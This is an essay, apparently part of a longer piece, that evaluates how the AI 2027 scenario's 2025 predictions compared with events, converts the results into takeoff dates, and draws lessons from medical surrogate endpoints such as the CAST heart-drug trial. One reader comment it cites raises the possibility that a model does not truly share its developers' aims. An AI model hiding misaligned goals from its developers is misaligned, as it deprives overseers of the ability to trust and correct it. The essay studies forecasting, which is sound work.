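*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. During 2027, AI systems in the story take over all coding and then improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The story includes several checkable results before then. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the story, compared the part about 2025 with what had happened.

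| Measure | Scenario | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start over the others | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For quantities, Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each comparison into a pace, where 100% means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario. The valuation in the scenario reached $500 billion two months after publication, while OpenAI's took six months, so on this measure alone events moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Their combined figure for all the quantities was roughly 65%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

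The overall figure depends a lot on how the graders combine the results. Seven of the 15 quantities concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo regard as less central, so they averaged by category and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for using categories is fair, but they published it with the results. If they had fixed the weights in April 2025, readers would know that the results hadn't influenced the choice.

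For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, one of the most important measures, the result depends on which version of the prediction is used. The length grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph that had been shared with readers.

A revised baseline also distorted the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project says its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI coding tools. The project's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as that original estimate, so the measure shows little progress even if the real speed-up grew.

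Since the grading, revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario, and the valuation seems roughly on schedule, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

### From a grade to a date

At 65% of the predicted pace, progress that takes two years in the scenario takes 2 / 0.65, or about 3.1 years, if the pace stays constant. Applying the same calculation from the publication date in April 2025 moves the takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, as follows:

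| Pace | Time for two years of the scenario | Takeoff begins (scenario: start of 2027) | Takeoff ends (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 3.4 years | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | 3.1 years | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | 2.7 years | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | 2.4 years | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The 65% row matches Lifland and Kokotajlo's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The predicted end of takeoff differs by about a year and a half between the top and bottom rows, though all four paces come from the same early results.

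A constant pace is also a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years, and adjusting for this moves the takeoff in their model to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But automated research could speed progress up. Their own forecasts also don't simply follow the rescaled scenario. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

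The calculation changes only how fast the scenario unfolds. It assumes that test scores, revenue and computing power lead to automated research, and that automated research leads to superintelligence within a year or two. Someone who expects the same test scores but no takeoff would have predicted much the same 2025, so that year's results do little to show who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a similar point about timelines. Two people can expect test scores to rise equally fast, yet one may expect advanced AI later because they think the scores are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

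In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive from trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and price. But algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed, which was enough to make the whole estimate badly wrong. A leader who had checked only spending and price would have become more confident in the wrong date.

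The equivalent input in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, since the takeoff depends on it. This speedup is among the hardest milestones to measure. METR's trial found a slowdown, while in a survey of technical staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported coding twice as fast, but the two studies covered different tools, people and tasks. Well-measured milestones, such as revenue, are further from the scenario's conclusion.

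### Why the scenario has no proper score

AI 2027 does not give probabilities for its events, so they can't be scored with a proper score, which compares a stated probability with a result. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he considers specific hypotheses valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

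Suppose a scenario contains ten specific events and four of them happen. If the writers gave each a 40% chance, they were perfectly calibrated and their Brier score is 0.24. If they gave each 90%, they were badly overconfident and the score is 0.49. The scenario's text is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which score is correct.

Readers can measure the error in a single figure for a quantity, such as $18 billion in revenue. If the authors had said that every figure was their median, scoring the absolute error would have rewarded them for stating their medians honestly. But a timeline near one author's median doesn't mean that every detail is a median. A pace of 65% usefully describes how events compared with the story, but it doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident. In a future scenario, they could fix this by giving each quantity a range that they believe has an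 80% chance of containing the result.

Even then, some of the scenario's most important claims would remain hard to score. Another reader, commenting beneath *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, points out that test scores and revenue have clear results, but nobody can grade the claim that a model shares its developers' aims until something goes wrong. An advisor's milestones for the chip plan could likewise include precise figures for yield but nothing checkable about the rival state's intentions.

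### When a medical milestone misled doctors

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when the outcome that matters takes years to appear. They may measure blood pressure, for example, instead of waiting to count strokes. Such an early measurement is called a surrogate endpoint. Because researchers have tested thousands of treatments on many patients each, they can sometimes find out whether a surrogate is a good substitute for the outcome.

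The best-known failure involves the treatment of heart attack survivors. Many survivors have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have them often are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, on the reasonable theory that fewer of them would mean fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory. Its organisers first gave the drugs to each patient to see whether they worked, and the main comparison included patients whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed. Chance then decided whether each patient took the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported these deaths after an average of ten months:

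| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Mortality was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate in the same patients in whom they had passed their milestone. They even increased deaths from the problem they were supposed to prevent, probably because they could set off a different, fatal disturbance in a damaged heart.

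An individual doctor would have found this harm very hard to notice. Among 50 such patients on the drugs, about four would die within ten months, compared with about two without the drugs. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack, and each patient's recordings would have shown the drug working. The harm became clear only through comparison with a placebo group, in a study of about 1,500 patients.

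### What makes a surrogate reliable

Before the trial, doctors knew that patients with more irregular beats died more often, but this correlation across patients does not show that removing the beats saves lives. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter criterion in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome, so once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict their chance of dying.

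This closely resembles Roche and Shogenji's condition that evidence supports a final claim only through the middle one. The heart drugs did not meet it because they also affected survival other than by suppressing irregular beats. A subsidy for chip plants might not meet it either, if it produces an excellent yield but also leads allied suppliers to close their plants.

Prentice's criterion is hard to confirm, since a trial that finds no remaining effect of the treatment may have been too small to detect one. So researchers also compare many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the final outcome.

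One surrogate that has held up well comes from trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, where researchers used to wait five years to see how many patients survived. In *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies*, Sargent and colleagues (2005) examined 18 trials with 20,898 patients to see whether the share alive and free of cancer after three years could replace five-year survival. Treatment effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92, and the measures led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons.

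The link is so strong because about 80% of recurrences came within three years, and most patients whose cancer had returned by then died before the fifth year. The surrogate is close to the final outcome in mechanism and in time, so using it saves only two years.

Even a good surrogate can become less reliable. As later treatments kept patients alive longer after a recurrence, three-year results no longer predicted five-year survival as well, and researchers had to follow patients longer to see the full effect.

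A milestone that predicts the long-term outcome for one kind of treatment may not predict it for another. Trials of statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, have repeatedly shown that larger reductions prevent more heart attacks and strokes. Torcetrapib, a different type of drug, also lowered LDL, by about 25%, and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. These results alone would have strongly supported approving it. But in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter and colleagues (2007) reported a trial with about 15,000 patients in which 93 of those who took the drug died, compared with 59 of those who didn't.

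### Strategies that happen only once

Sargent and colleagues could compare the surrogate with the final outcome 25 times. Nobody has yet made such a comparison between METR's finding and an existential catastrophe, or between the *AI 2027* milestones and a takeoff. Confidence in those links has to come from a theory of how one event leads to the other. Informed people disagree about that theory, and more accurate forecasts of the milestones would not settle the disagreement.

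The chip plan falls in between. Governments have subsidised factories before, and the leader's staff could look up which programmes met their early production targets and whether they later achieved their aims. They might find a few dozen programmes, in different countries, industries and decades. That would be much better than nothing, but officials chose where to subsidise, so the successful programmes may have had advantages that the subsidy did not create.

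Some parts of the plan have better evidence than the plan as a whole. Many chip plants have raised their yields over time, so engineers can estimate from experience how a yield in 2029 relates to the cost and volume of production in 2032. Very few countries have been in a comparable position, so experience is a much weaker guide to whether that production would keep the country supplied during a confrontation with this particular rival. The leader can give the yield result considerable weight when judging future production, but must rely mostly on argument for the rest.

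She also has no comparison group, so even the result in 2036 won't show what would have happened without the plants. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs had no comparison group either until the trial, even though they had far more patients to observe than a country has strategies.
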